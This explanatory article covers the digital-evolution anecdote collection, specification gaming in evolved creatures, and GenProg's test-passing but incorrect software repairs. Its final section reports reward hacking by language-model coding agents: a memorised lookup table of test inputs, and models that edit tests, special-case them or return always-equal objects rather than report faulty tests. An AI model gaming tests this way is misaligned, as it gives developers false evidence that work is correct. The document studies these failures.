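# The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution: how evolved programs exploited their goals, and how AI alignment writers retell the stories

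## What is the collection, and how was it made?

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), collects anecdotes from researchers who run evolution inside computers, each about an experiment that surprised them. In some, a program earned a high score without doing the job the score was supposed to measure. In others, the result was better than anyone had hoped. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic organised the work. The final version, published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020, has 53 authors and 32 anecdotes. Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, have since retold several of the stories.

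### Evolution as a search method

An evolutionary algorithm searches for solutions over many generations by copying candidates with random changes and keeping those that score best. Lehman and colleagues explain it with a legged robot learning to walk. The candidates are controllers, the programs that move the robot's legs. The researcher runs each controller in a starting population and measures how far the robot gets before it falls. The computer copies the controllers that took the robot farthest, changes the copies at random, and tests them in the same way. Most changes make a controller worse, but a few improve it. After enough rounds, the robot walks much farther than it did at the start, although nobody has programmed a gait.

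In this example, the fitness function, or the automatic score that decides which candidates reproduce, is distance before falling. The researcher wants a stable walk, but that goal affects the search only through this score. A controller that raises the score in some other way, such as by one long forward topple, will leave just as many offspring.

Lehman and colleagues compare this kind of selection to horse breeding, where a breeder picks the fastest animals and mates them. Digital evolution can also be open-ended, with no target or explicit fitness function. Programs then copy themselves and compete for limited resources, such as processor time or storage space, and those that keep copying themselves persist. Engineers mostly use fitness functions because they want a particular result, while researchers who study evolution for its own sake often prefer the open-ended kind.

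"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" defines digital evolution as any evolutionary process whose algorithm and genetic material are both digital. This includes physical robots, as long as the evolving part is software, but excludes attempts to make artificial life from chemicals.

Two terms from outside the field also matter here. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its intended quantity once people or programs optimise for it. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in a glossary of open scholarship, quotes Strathern's 1997 version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

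### From lab meetings to a journal

The idea for the collection came out of lab meetings at Michigan State University, where Clune was a doctoral student. Clune recalled in a podcast interview, Software Engineering Daily's *Digital Evolution* (2018), that people presenting their research would often mention something funny that had happened while they were setting up an experiment. After Clune's adviser, Charles Ofria, told a particularly good story, lab member Elizabeth Ostrowski said they should try to write these stories down. About ten years passed before anyone did so on a large scale. In the meantime, *The surprising creativity of digital evolution* (Ellefsen and Clune, 2015), a short magazine piece, included three of the stories, and all three reappear in the collection that later took its title.

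For the larger project, the organisers borrowed a method from Tim Taylor, who had already written an article through an open call that made contributors co-authors. They asked for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists, inviting descriptions from researchers who had seen evolution, or any other kind of optimisation, do something surprising in their lab. The organisers received 90 submissions and selected what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone who had co-written a selected submission became a co-author of the paper. The published anecdotes represent the work of more than 50 researchers.

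The organisers asked for surprises and kept the best ones, so readers cannot tell from the collection how many evolutionary experiments went as planned.

Lehman and colleagues posted the first version as a preprint on 9 March 2018, revised it twice that year, and posted a fourth version on 21 November 2019. An earlier version had 27 anecdotes and called its first category "selection gone wild", a label also used in the 2018 podcast. The journal version, published in the spring 2020 issue of *Artificial Life*, has 32 anecdotes and calls that category "misspecified fitness functions". The International Society of Artificial Life gave the paper an outstanding paper award for 2020, according to the University of British Columbia's notice *Outstanding Paper of 2020* (2021).

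### First-hand and fact-checked

Lehman and colleagues describe the accounts as first-hand and the collection as fact-checked. "First-hand" means that the people who ran the experiments, or their close collaborators, supplied the stories and put their names to them. At least one experiment is an exception. Adrian Thompson's well-known experiment, in which an evolved circuit depended on the manufacturing quirks of one chip, appears as a comparison inside another researcher's story, and Thompson is not a co-author.

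It is less clear what "fact-checked" means. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* aims to "collect and validate the true stories from the original scientists", but it describes no procedure for validating them, such as rerunning old code or going through logs. Clune's remarks in the interview suggest that the checking consisted mostly of getting the stories from the scientists involved. Researchers had been trading these stories over beers without anyone verifying them, and "sometimes you don't know if the fish has gotten a lot bigger". Asking the person who was there is more reliable, though it still depends on that person's memory. Many entries also cite an earlier publication or link to a video, which readers can check. A few details have less support. One entry describes robots that found food and then hid their signal light from competitors by driving behind it, and the only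 source given is "personal communication".

Ofria's story suggests how much the sourcing matters. He wanted to stop digital organisms (small self-copying programs) from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted those that replicated faster. The organisms still evolved to replicate faster. In the 2015 magazine piece, Ellefsen and Clune wrote that the organisms had come to answer the test's logic problems incorrectly. In the collection, which Ofria co-authored, the organisms stopped replicating in response to the test's inputs. Both versions have the same moral, but they describe different mechanisms, even though Clune had worked in the lab where it happened.

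### The four categories

The organisers chose the anecdotes first, then found that the selection "roughly clustered" into four groups. The journal version arranges the anecdotes under 27 headings, some of which cover more than one.

| Category | What the anecdotes have in common | Headings |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | The score rewarded something other than what the experimenter had in mind | 5 |
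| Unintended debugging | The search exploited an unknown fault in software or hardware | 6 |
| Exceeded expectations | The solution was valid, and the experimenter had not thought of it or had thought it impossible | 8 |
| Convergence with biology | The outcome resembled something in nature, though nobody had built it in | 8 |

Failures account for 11 of the 27 headings. The other 16 mostly report successes or scientific findings, which readers who know only the collection's most quoted stories can easily miss.

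Elbow walking is a good example of exceeded expectations. Antoine Cully, Clune and two colleagues were working on a six-legged robot that could adapt within two minutes to a broken leg or motor. They prepared many different gaits in simulation, so that a damaged robot could try a few and find one that still worked. To get variety, they described each gait by six numbers, the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. An evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites then searched for the fastest gait at every combination of those numbers.

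One combination was zero ground contact for all six feet. The team assumed that no gait could fill that slot, and according to Clune they nearly left it out, but including it was easier in the code. The results included a fairly good solution for that slot. The study's first author assumed that this meant a bug and that weeks of experiments would have to be rerun. Then he watched the video and saw that the simulated robot had flipped onto its back and was moving on its elbows, with its feet in the air.

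This case doesn't belong with the cheats, because the team asked for fast movement without foot contact and the robot achieved it. The team also wanted unusual gaits, because a robot with damaged legs may need one. The researchers deliberately left the first few tenths of a second of the simulation out of the scoring, to judge the settled gait rather than the starting position, and this gave the robot time to turn over.

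The best-known case of convergence with biology is Tierra, an open-ended evolution system that the biologist Tom Ray built in 1990. Its organisms are short machine-code programs that copy themselves, with deliberate copying errors that cause mutations. The system removes the oldest programs and those that cause the most errors. Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but it produced a complex ecology the first time it ran without crashing.

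Parasites were part of that ecology. A Tierra program uses templates, short patterns in its code, to mark where to jump next. A jump could also land in a neighbour's code if the neighbour had a matching template. Some programs lost their own copying instructions and ran a neighbour's instead. They spread because they were shorter and so took less processor time to copy. Programs whose templates no longer matched escaped the parasites, until parasites with new templates got around this defence. Later, hyperparasites evolved that captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves. Ray had set no target, so these programs had no score to exploit. He was surprised by how soon and how closely the system came to resemble natural ecology.

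The boundaries between the categories are not sharp. The unintended debugging category includes a robot arm whose gripper the researchers had disabled. The arm struck a box at just the right angle to force the gripper open. That defeated the purpose of the experiment, but it involved no software fault and could as well count as an unexpected valid solution. The category on convergence with biology includes "bloat", the tendency of evolved programs to fill up with useless code. Bloat protects a program's offspring from harmful mutations, and biologists know similar effects in nature, but it is also a nuisance for the programmer because it makes the search very slow.

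### Why the authors wanted these stories in print

Stories passed on by word of mouth change over time, and some are lost when the people who know them retire. Some surprises were published (elbow walking was part of a paper in *Nature*), but Lehman and colleagues say that most were not, for three reasons. Many scientists consider surprise too subjective for a research article. The surprising event was usually irrelevant to the research question or got in the way of studying it. Researchers also conventionally report the final, successful experiments as if they had run no others, and reviewers often punish those who don't. Misevic said in the podcast that what went wrong in month five of a two-year project does not make it into the paper.

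Useful findings can be lost this way too. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, was studying digital organisms that released a substance that helped their neighbours but put themselves at a disadvantage. When the researchers increased the disadvantage, most populations lost the genes for the substance, but some kept them through repeated runs. Frénoy examined the genomes by hand and found that the surviving genes overlapped with others essential to metabolism, so a mutation could hardly remove one without damaging the other. He thought this was an uninteresting artefact of the software until colleagues at a lab meeting told him that overlapping genes exist in nature. The result was later published.

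The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution was also written with biologists in mind. Researchers in digital evolution often met the objection that their work was "only a simulation" and so could not inform biology. Lehman and colleagues reply that digital evolution is a real instance of evolution, because evolution needs only replication, variation and selection, and a computer can supply all three. People in the field had long used anecdotes like these to argue to biologists and reviewers that evolving programs can be creative, which the paper defines as producing something both new and effective. Lehman and colleagues concede that such arguments "lack teeth" when the anecdotes are hearsay, so they wanted a record that researchers could cite. The paper also draws a connection to AI safety and offers practical advice, chiefly that researchers should expect their first fitness function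 to be wrong and should look at what an evolved solution does before trusting its score.

The collection depends on the outcomes having been surprising. "The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" defines surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, wherever the expectations came from, and acknowledges that surprise is part of the experimenter's subjective experience. To explain how a program can surprise the person who wrote it, the paper uses a standard result in computer science, that for many programs there is no way to know the outcome without running them.

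*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also warns about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once one knows the outcome. Most of the stories come with an explanation, which may make readers feel that the researcher should have seen the result coming, and the paper asks them to allow for this. It maintains that experimenters are generally in a good position to report their own surprise, but offers no independent evidence that they were as surprised as the stories suggest. It proposes surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them, while noting that a survey would rely on self-reports just as the anecdotes do. It suggests that avoiding self-reports would probably require something expensive, such as recording physiological signals while experimenters work.

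## How did evolved creatures and programs score well without doing the task?

An evolved program can score well without doing its task only if a flaw in the experiment allows it. In some of the collection's stories, the flaw was in the score itself. In others, it was in the test conditions, or in the simulator or game used for the test. Where the flaw lies determines what the researcher has to fix. Several of the stories have no written source apart from the collection, so it also matters who else recorded them.

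### Faults in the score

In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved the bodies of virtual creatures, made of connected blocks, together with the small networks that drove their joints. For movement on land, he scored each creature on its average ground speed over a simulated life of ten seconds. He hoped for limbs or snakelike crawling, but according to Lehman and colleagues, the first attempts produced tall, rigid creatures that moved by falling over. Some continued into a somersault, which carried them farther.

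A tall body has a lot of potential energy, and falling turns that energy into speed. When a rigid pole two metres high topples, its centre of mass moves about a metre sideways without any work from a muscle, and a taller pole's moves farther. Falling is also much easier to evolve than walking, because a single mutation can lengthen a block, while a gait needs several joints to move at the right times.

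Sims addressed the falling problem by letting each creature collapse before scoring began. He ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass settled at a stable minimum height. Switching off the muscles was a useful precaution, because the robot in the elbow-walking study had time to turn over during the unscored opening moments. Sims described the problem and his remedy in 1994, so the core of the story does not depend on later recollection. On *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, the web page for his video of the results, Sims (1994) also directs viewers to outtakes showing "unexpected methods of cheating".

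Peter Krčah of Charles University in Prague built on Sims's work with a different simulator, and needed two attempts to define a jump. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached during the test. Most of them were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally the search produced a tall, motionless tower. A tower could compete because its centre of gravity was already high. If the centre of gravity is roughly halfway up the body, a 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm raises it to about 14.5 cm, while a 30 cm tower has it at about 15 cm without moving.

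Krčah's second score was the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower would score almost nothing. Yet some of the new creatures were again extremely tall, and their scores were nearly ten times better than before. When Krčah watched them, he saw a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up. Because the foot had started as the lowest block, the height of its swing counted as the height of a jump.

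A score that measured the height of whichever block was lowest at each moment would have given the pole little credit, because its head was near the ground while its foot was in the air. Sims had used a similar measure for his own jumpers. Lehman and colleagues do not report how Krčah repaired his second score, and their collection is the only source for the towers and the pole. Krčah's 2008 conference talk, *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, lists jumping as one of four tasks but mentions neither exploit. It compares algorithms by how many evaluations each needed to reach a preset winning score, so a trick that reached that score would also have counted as a win unless someone had looked at the creature and excluded it.

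The collection is also the only source here for William Punch's story. Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 carbon atoms. Their fitness function was the energy calculated by a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, with lower energy scoring better. The search returned very low-energy arrangements in which all the atoms sat at the same point. Real atoms cannot do this, but the model had no rule against it, presumably because nobody had thought of using it on such a case.

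When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the physics model had not covered that case. The physicists then changed the model so that atoms could not overlap. The next run again produced excellent scores by violating a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. One could also call this a fault in the simulator, because the same model supplied both the physics and the score.

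Two further cases in the collection involve requirements so obvious to experts that nobody had written them down. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as two designs that earlier work had judged probably optimal. It met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer's team tried to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions, scoring candidates by a standard geological criterion. Evolution produced layouts that scored very highly, but the collection quotes an earlier publication in which an expert rejected them at once as chaotic piles of many-sided rocks.

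### Faults in the test conditions

A sound score can still mislead if the test contains a pattern that the real task would not. Ellefsen, Clune and Jean-Baptiste Mouret studied how neural networks can learn new things without forgetting what they already know. Their simulated agents met a series of edible and poisonous objects and had to learn which were which from reward and punishment. The researchers randomly changed which objects were edible in every generation, so that evolution could not build the answer into the network.

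Some networks that scored well had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could get every object right by eating after poison and abstaining after food, without any information about the object in front of it. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

Ofria's digital organisms were harder to deal with and kept evolving to replicate faster despite his test. According to the collection, he was studying how organisms adapt to high mutation rates. Organisms that performed certain computational tasks ran their code faster and so replicated faster. Ofria wanted to separate this advantage from robustness, the ability to withstand harmful mutations, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted the ones that replicated fast.

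Replication rates stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms that stopped replicating when they received those inputs passed the test, then replicated faster than their parents once back in the population.

Ofria first tried to fix this by giving the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates still rose because organisms evolved to perform the rate-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half of the time had a 50% chance of looking slow during its test. If it passed, it could then benefit from the tasks in the population. The system tested an organism only when a mutation occurred, so a lucky result could also benefit any unmutated copies it made afterwards.

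Ofria finally fixed the problem by no longer relying on the separate test. Instead, he tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed, during the experiment, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Because he was now measuring the same replication that gave an organism its advantage, an organism that slowed down to avoid deletion also lost that advantage.

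This experiment had no fitness function in the usual sense. The organisms competed to replicate, and Ofria's test filtered out some of them. Any mutant that happened to pass the test and still replicate quickly would leave more descendants. The organisms didn't need any representation of being tested for this to happen.

### Faults in the simulator or game

Most simulators calculate motion in small time steps, and each step introduces a small error. These errors may be too small to notice in a typical motion, but a search that tries thousands of unusual bodies and movements will keep any that turn an error into a higher score.

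Some of Sims's swimmers scored well by exploiting errors in his physics simulator. It at first used the Euler method, the simplest way to calculate motion step by step, which was accurate enough for ordinary movements but accumulated errors in fast ones. According to Lehman and colleagues, some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which gave them energy from nowhere and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

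A weight on a frictionless spring illustrates how this can happen. The example is a standard textbook one, and is not Sims's code. Let x be the weight's position, v its velocity and w the frequency at which it swings back and forth, in radians per second. Its acceleration is −w²x. The Euler method moves time forward by a step of length h and treats velocity and acceleration as constant during that step:

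- new x = x + hv
- new v = v − hw²x

For a weight of one unit of mass, the energy is ½(v² + w²x²). With a real spring without friction, this would stay constant. With the new x and v in the formula, the terms containing xv cancel, leaving the old energy multiplied by 1 + (wh)².

That factor is always greater than 1, so the simulated weight gains energy at every step. How much it gains depends heavily on the frequency:

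| wh | Energy factor per step | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0001 | 1.01 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 2.7 times | about 21,000 times |

The second weight swings ten times as fast as the first but is simulated with the same step length. The slow weight would look correct to anyone watching, while the fast one would soon fly off. Unlike a free spring, a creature's limb is driven by muscles and slowed by water, but the same kind of error lets the creature benefit from rapid twitching.

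Sims used a more accurate method in his finished system, one that adjusts the length of the step based on its estimated error. He also wrote in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any energy leak, even one caused by rounding. The specific story of the twitching swimmers comes from the collection, as does a similar one about his jumpers, in which an error in the collision code threw a creature into the air if two corners of its body touched in a certain way. After Sims patched these faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that did not violate the laws of physics.

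Nearly twenty years later, a shortcut meant to save computing time caused a related problem. Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved soft robots made of small cubes. Some cubes were stiff, some were soft, and some rhythmically swelled and shrank by 20%, like muscle. The basic score was how far the robot's centre of mass moved over ten of these cycles.

The collection adds details that the 2013 paper does not mention. The simulator used shorter time steps for robots with more cubes, which it treated as less stable. Robots evolved to have only a few cubes, which gave them long time steps. During one long step, the lowest cubes could sink into the floor before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator then applied an upward force to push them out, giving the robot energy that its muscles had not supplied. By repeating this cycle, the robot vibrated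 and drifted quickly across the floor.

The team increased damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and adjusted the calculation of the time step so that cubes sank into the floor less. Cheney and MacCurdy co-wrote both the collection and the 2013 paper, so the account is first-hand, but the 2013 paper does not mention the exploit. It does describe a gait called "Jitter", but this is a different behavior in which a long-bodied robot bounces its rear section up and down, and Cheney and colleagues present it as an ordinary way of moving.

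Robert Feldt's evolved programs exploited the way computers store numbers. In 1997 he was evolving software to brake planes as they landed on an aircraft carrier. An incoming plane hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the braking pressure on the drums. A good solution had to stop the plane quickly without overstressing the plane, hook, cable or pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

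Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. When the hook caught the cable, the calculated force could overflow, or become too large for the computer to store. The simulator then sometimes recorded the force as zero, which meant no stress and a perfect score. Braking that hard would have been a terrible solution in reality. The collection's heading calls this a floating-point overflow, although floating-point numbers that grow too large normally become "infinity", and rolling over to zero is typical of whole-number formats. The collection is the only source here for the incident, and it does not explain which operation produced the zero or how Feldt corrected it. According to the collection, the experience led him to propose evolution as a tool for finding software bugs, an idea he published from 1998 onwards.

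Evolved programs can exploit flaws in other programs as well as bugs in a simulator. In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen's AI class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output format let it choose squares extremely far away. It won many games by choosing such a square at the start, because the opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed.

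The Q*bert story has the most detailed independent record. In this Atari game, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter evolved neural networks with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers to play it from the pixels on the screen. In each round, the computer made 798 randomly altered copies of the current network, let each play one game, and combined the 50 highest-scoring copies into the next network. This process produced two odd strategies.

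In one, the player waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed it to its death. The original paper and the collection give different reasons why this worked. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player lost a life each time but earned enough points from the kill to gain another. The collection attributes the trick to a known bug that kept the game from counting the jump as a lost life. If the first explanation is right, the game worked correctly and only the points system was at fault. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both papers, but neither explains the difference.

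The other strategy did depend on a bug. The player completed the first level and then hopped around, seemingly at random. Instead of moving on to the next level, the game made the platforms blink and kept adding points, and the researchers did not know why. The score approached a million before the game reached its time limit of 100,000 frames. The collection gives the previous record as about 24,000, a figure that does not appear in the original paper. It also reports that the on-screen counter rolled over many times because it stops at 99,999, and that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

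The score of nearly a million came from an unusually good game. The researchers trained three networks with this method and tested each in 30 games with slightly different starts. The best network failed to trigger the bug in most of its games, and 22 of the 30 ended with a low score. It averaged about 263,000, while the other two averaged about 16,700 and 5,100. An unreliable exploit could still do well in training because each candidate played only one game per round, so a single lucky game would put it at the top of the ranking.

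Neither account reports a fix. Atari games are a standard benchmark whose stated objective is to maximise the score. *Back to Basics* lists the "unprecedented high scores" among its contributions, so the experimenters did not treat the result as a failure.

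## Did a program really "fix" sorting by outputting nothing, and how common is that?

The sorting story comes from automated program repair, the use of software to fix bugs in other software. Westley Weimer, ThanhVu Nguyen, Claire Le Goues and Stephanie Forrest introduced GenProg, a repair tool that uses an evolutionary algorithm, in 2009. The user supplies a faulty program and a test suite, which is a set of automatic checks used in place of a definition of correct behaviour. At least one test fails because of the bug, and the rest pass and are included to catch repairs that break what already works.

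GenProg records which parts of the program run during the failing tests and concentrates its changes there. A mutation either deletes a piece of the program or copies one in from elsewhere in the same program. GenProg writes no new code, on the assumption that the programmer has probably already written the right logic somewhere. Fitness is a weighted count of the tests passed. GenProg combines and mutates the better candidates until one passes every test or time runs out. Deletion is one of the few changes GenProg can make, and a deletion doesn't lower a candidate's fitness unless a test uses the deleted code.

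### The empty list

The story goes back at least to the slides for Weimer's 2013 keynote, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. MIT Lincoln Laboratory had tried GenProg on a buggy sorting program, with tests that checked only whether the output was in sorted order. GenProg's fix was "always output the empty set". Lehman and colleagues, including Weimer, tell the story the same way and add that the original program, which the patch bypassed entirely, had failed only some of the time.

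Neither account describes anything like a common retelling, in which the program deletes items from the list until the remaining ones are in order. But both are brief and don't give the code, the tests or the date, and Weimer was describing another organisation's trial of his tool.

The empty list passed because the test only checked that each item in the output was no larger than the next. Given the input [3, 1, 2], the output [1, 2, 3] passes because both of its neighbouring pairs are in order. The outputs [1] and [] also pass, because they have no neighbouring pairs that could be out of order.

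Being in order is only half of what sorting means. The output must also contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. A second test can check that:

| Output for [3, 1, 2] | In order? | Same items? |
|---|---|---|
| [] | yes | no |
| [1] | yes | no |
| [0, 0, 0] | yes | no |
| [3, 1, 2] | no | yes |
| [1, 2, 3] | yes | yes |

Only the correct answer passes both tests. If a test checked the length instead of the items, [0, 0, 0] would also pass. The tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries, so a program that always printed [1, 2, 3] would pass on [3, 1, 2] and fail on almost every other input.

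### Other exploits from the same talk

One of GenProg's first subjects was nullhttpd, a small web server. It had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data such as a completed form. None of the five tests of ordinary behaviour, such as fetching a page, used POST. GenProg closed the hole by removing the POST function. According to Weimer, adding a sixth test led to a high-quality repair, and more tests also improved the repair of the sorting program.

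In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output with a file containing the trusted answer. GenProg's fix deleted the trusted file and output nothing. Lehman and colleagues report that many candidates suddenly received perfect scores while still being obviously broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran, and the test function then gave full marks to every other candidate too. AI safety researchers would call this reward tampering, because the program destroyed the file used to score it, whereas the sorting patch left its test alone and found an output that the test accepted.

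Other candidates exploited the software that ran the tests. To catch programs stuck in infinite loops, the researchers limited how much processor time a candidate could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which takes almost no processor time. When GenProg was used to repair the programming language PHP, its test software and PHP's used different rules for reading the code a program returns when it ends. A crash could therefore register as a pass, and GenProg produced a repair that crashed every time.

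Weimer proposed three questions to ask about any test used for program repair:

- Can an empty program pass it?
- Can an infinite loop pass it?
- Can a program that always crashes pass it?

The sorting test fails the first check because a program that does nothing produces nothing out of order. A test that passes any program finishing within ten seconds, one of Weimer's own examples, also fails it. But the checks would not have caught the deleted answer file, because an empty program would have left that file in place and failed the comparison. However good the test is, preventing that exploit requires blocking the candidate program's access to the file.

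### How many of GenProg's repairs were correct?

A talk about lessons learned naturally features the worst cases. In 2012, GenProg's creators reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs, which suggests that when it found a patch, the patch usually worked. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches, along with patches from two similar tools, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness of Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation System*.

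They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removed the defect. GenProg had plausible patches for only 18 of the 55 defects, even though a patch had to pass the tests to be accepted. Some of the test scripts didn't check the output, only that the program ended with exit code 0, the conventional signal for success. One accepted patch for PHP made the program exit immediately with code 0.

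| Tool | How it searches | Defects reported fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch | Plausible repairs equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | Evolution | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 14 of 18 |
| AE | Adaptive search | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| RSRepair | Random search | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 8 of 10 |

These figures count defects. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, 2015), a master's thesis on the same study, counted individual patches and found that 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches were equivalent to a single deletion. Often the failing test was the only one that used a particular feature, so removing the feature made the test pass. One such patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress non-empty files, and others opened new security holes.

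Since AE and RSRepair did the same thing without evolution, the problem was mostly the tests and the kinds of change the tools could make. Qi and colleagues illustrated this with Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. On the same 105 defects, it found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for 3, slightly better than GenProg. Deleting code can be the right repair, as it was in both of GenProg's correct patches.

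Weimer's remedy of adding tests eliminated the false repairs here but did not lead to any correct ones. Qi and colleagues repaired the faulty test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again on the 103 defects it had not correctly fixed. It produced patches for two of them, both incorrect, and produced none after the researchers added two more tests.

Qi offers two explanations. The first is that GenProg may be unable to build the right patch by deleting and copying existing code. A newer tool's set of possible patches included correct ones for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could have produced only 3 of those. The second is that the score gives evolution little guidance. Most of these defects came with a single failing test, so a candidate halfway to a repair scored no better than the unpatched program. Also, by Qi's count, 36 of the benchmark's 105 "bugs"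 were places where developers had deliberately changed what the program did, and a tool that only rearranges existing code may have had little chance with those.

### Patches that pass the tests they were built on

Qi and colleagues judged correctness by analysing patches to large programs. In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured it automatically on very small programs in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They used 998 buggy programs that students had submitted in an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis. The six assignments were simple, such as finding the median of three numbers, and the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long.

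Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements. The researchers generated the other, mostly by computer, so that it exercised every branch of the instructor's solution. They gave GenProg only the instructor's tests and used the generated ones to grade its patches. A patch that passed the instructor's tests but failed some of the generated ones was an overfitting patch, meaning that it fitted the available tests without being a correct repair.

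The main experiment used the 778 programs that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. GenProg was given a quarter, half, three quarters or all of those tests, and had 20 attempts for each program and share of the tests, 62,240 in total. It found a patch for 466 of the programs, about 60%. Every patch passed all the tests GenProg was given, but the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests. More thorough test suites led to better patches. For programs that already passed most of their tests, repair was about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them.

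The students overfitted too. While working, they could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not the tests themselves, and their final versions also failed some of the held-out tests. Neither GenProg nor the random-search tool did significantly better than the students. The students were beginners writing tiny programs, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional developers. But it suggests that the typical bad patch gets most cases right and fails on cases nobody had tested, which is much less extreme than outputting an empty list.

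In their retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), GenProg's creators accept that tests are an incomplete guide, since someone can always construct a program that satisfies a partial specification but fails the full one. But they object to treating every deletion as a failure, citing a 2012 case study.

In that study, a web server ran a version of PHP with a security hole in its text-replacement function. GenProg's patch closed the hole but also disabled replacements of single characters. The team replayed past traffic, including 12,000 requests that used PHP, and compared the responses. The share of responses that differed by even one byte was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Another patch, to the directory server OpenLDAP, removed a faulty loop and as a side effect limited request tags to 127. OpenLDAP defines only 30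 tags, so in practice the patch behaved exactly like the developers' own.

The web server result is good evidence that users of that site would not have noticed the missing feature. However, it covers only one site and one vulnerability, and past traffic cannot show what happens when someone needs the feature for the first time. Le Goues and colleagues say that whether such a deletion is acceptable depends on context, and that it may be when the vulnerability is severe and no human is available to fix it. A sorting program has only one function, so replacing its output with an empty list is not acceptable in any context.

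### Language models and their tests

Coding agents, language models that write, run and revise programs on their own, have largely replaced GenProg's random edits. Much of that work still relies on test suites for guidance and evaluation. Researchers now usually call it reward hacking when a system raises its score in a way its designers did not want.

Some coding agents run inside a search loop much like GenProg's, with a language model in place of random mutation. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested several such loops, including one that repeatedly picks the highest-scoring version of a program and asks the model to extend it. The 30 tasks ranged from a small data parser to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not the tests that checked the same features in combination, as the written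 specification required.

Nearly all the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests but often scored much lower on the hidden ones. Claude Code's gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, whichever loop the researchers used. Larger tasks tended to have larger gaps, and more rounds of search did not reliably close them. In one extreme case, an agent asked for a compiler wrote a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs, which is a larger version of the same exploit as a program that always prints [1, 2, 3].

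Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. An agent that builds each feature honestly but fails to make them work together shows the same kind of gap as one that memorises the tests. Smith and colleagues' term "overfitting" fits both cases without implying that either agent cheated.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) separated cheating from poor work by giving models programming tasks they could not pass honestly. They altered the tests of existing tasks to contradict the written instructions, for example by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3. They told the models to follow the instructions and to stop and report any faulty test, so a model could pass only by disobeying.

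OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one altered answer when it had to repair real software projects, as GenProg did. It passed 54% when the tests also contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one altered answer, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, or returned an object programmed to count as equal to anything.

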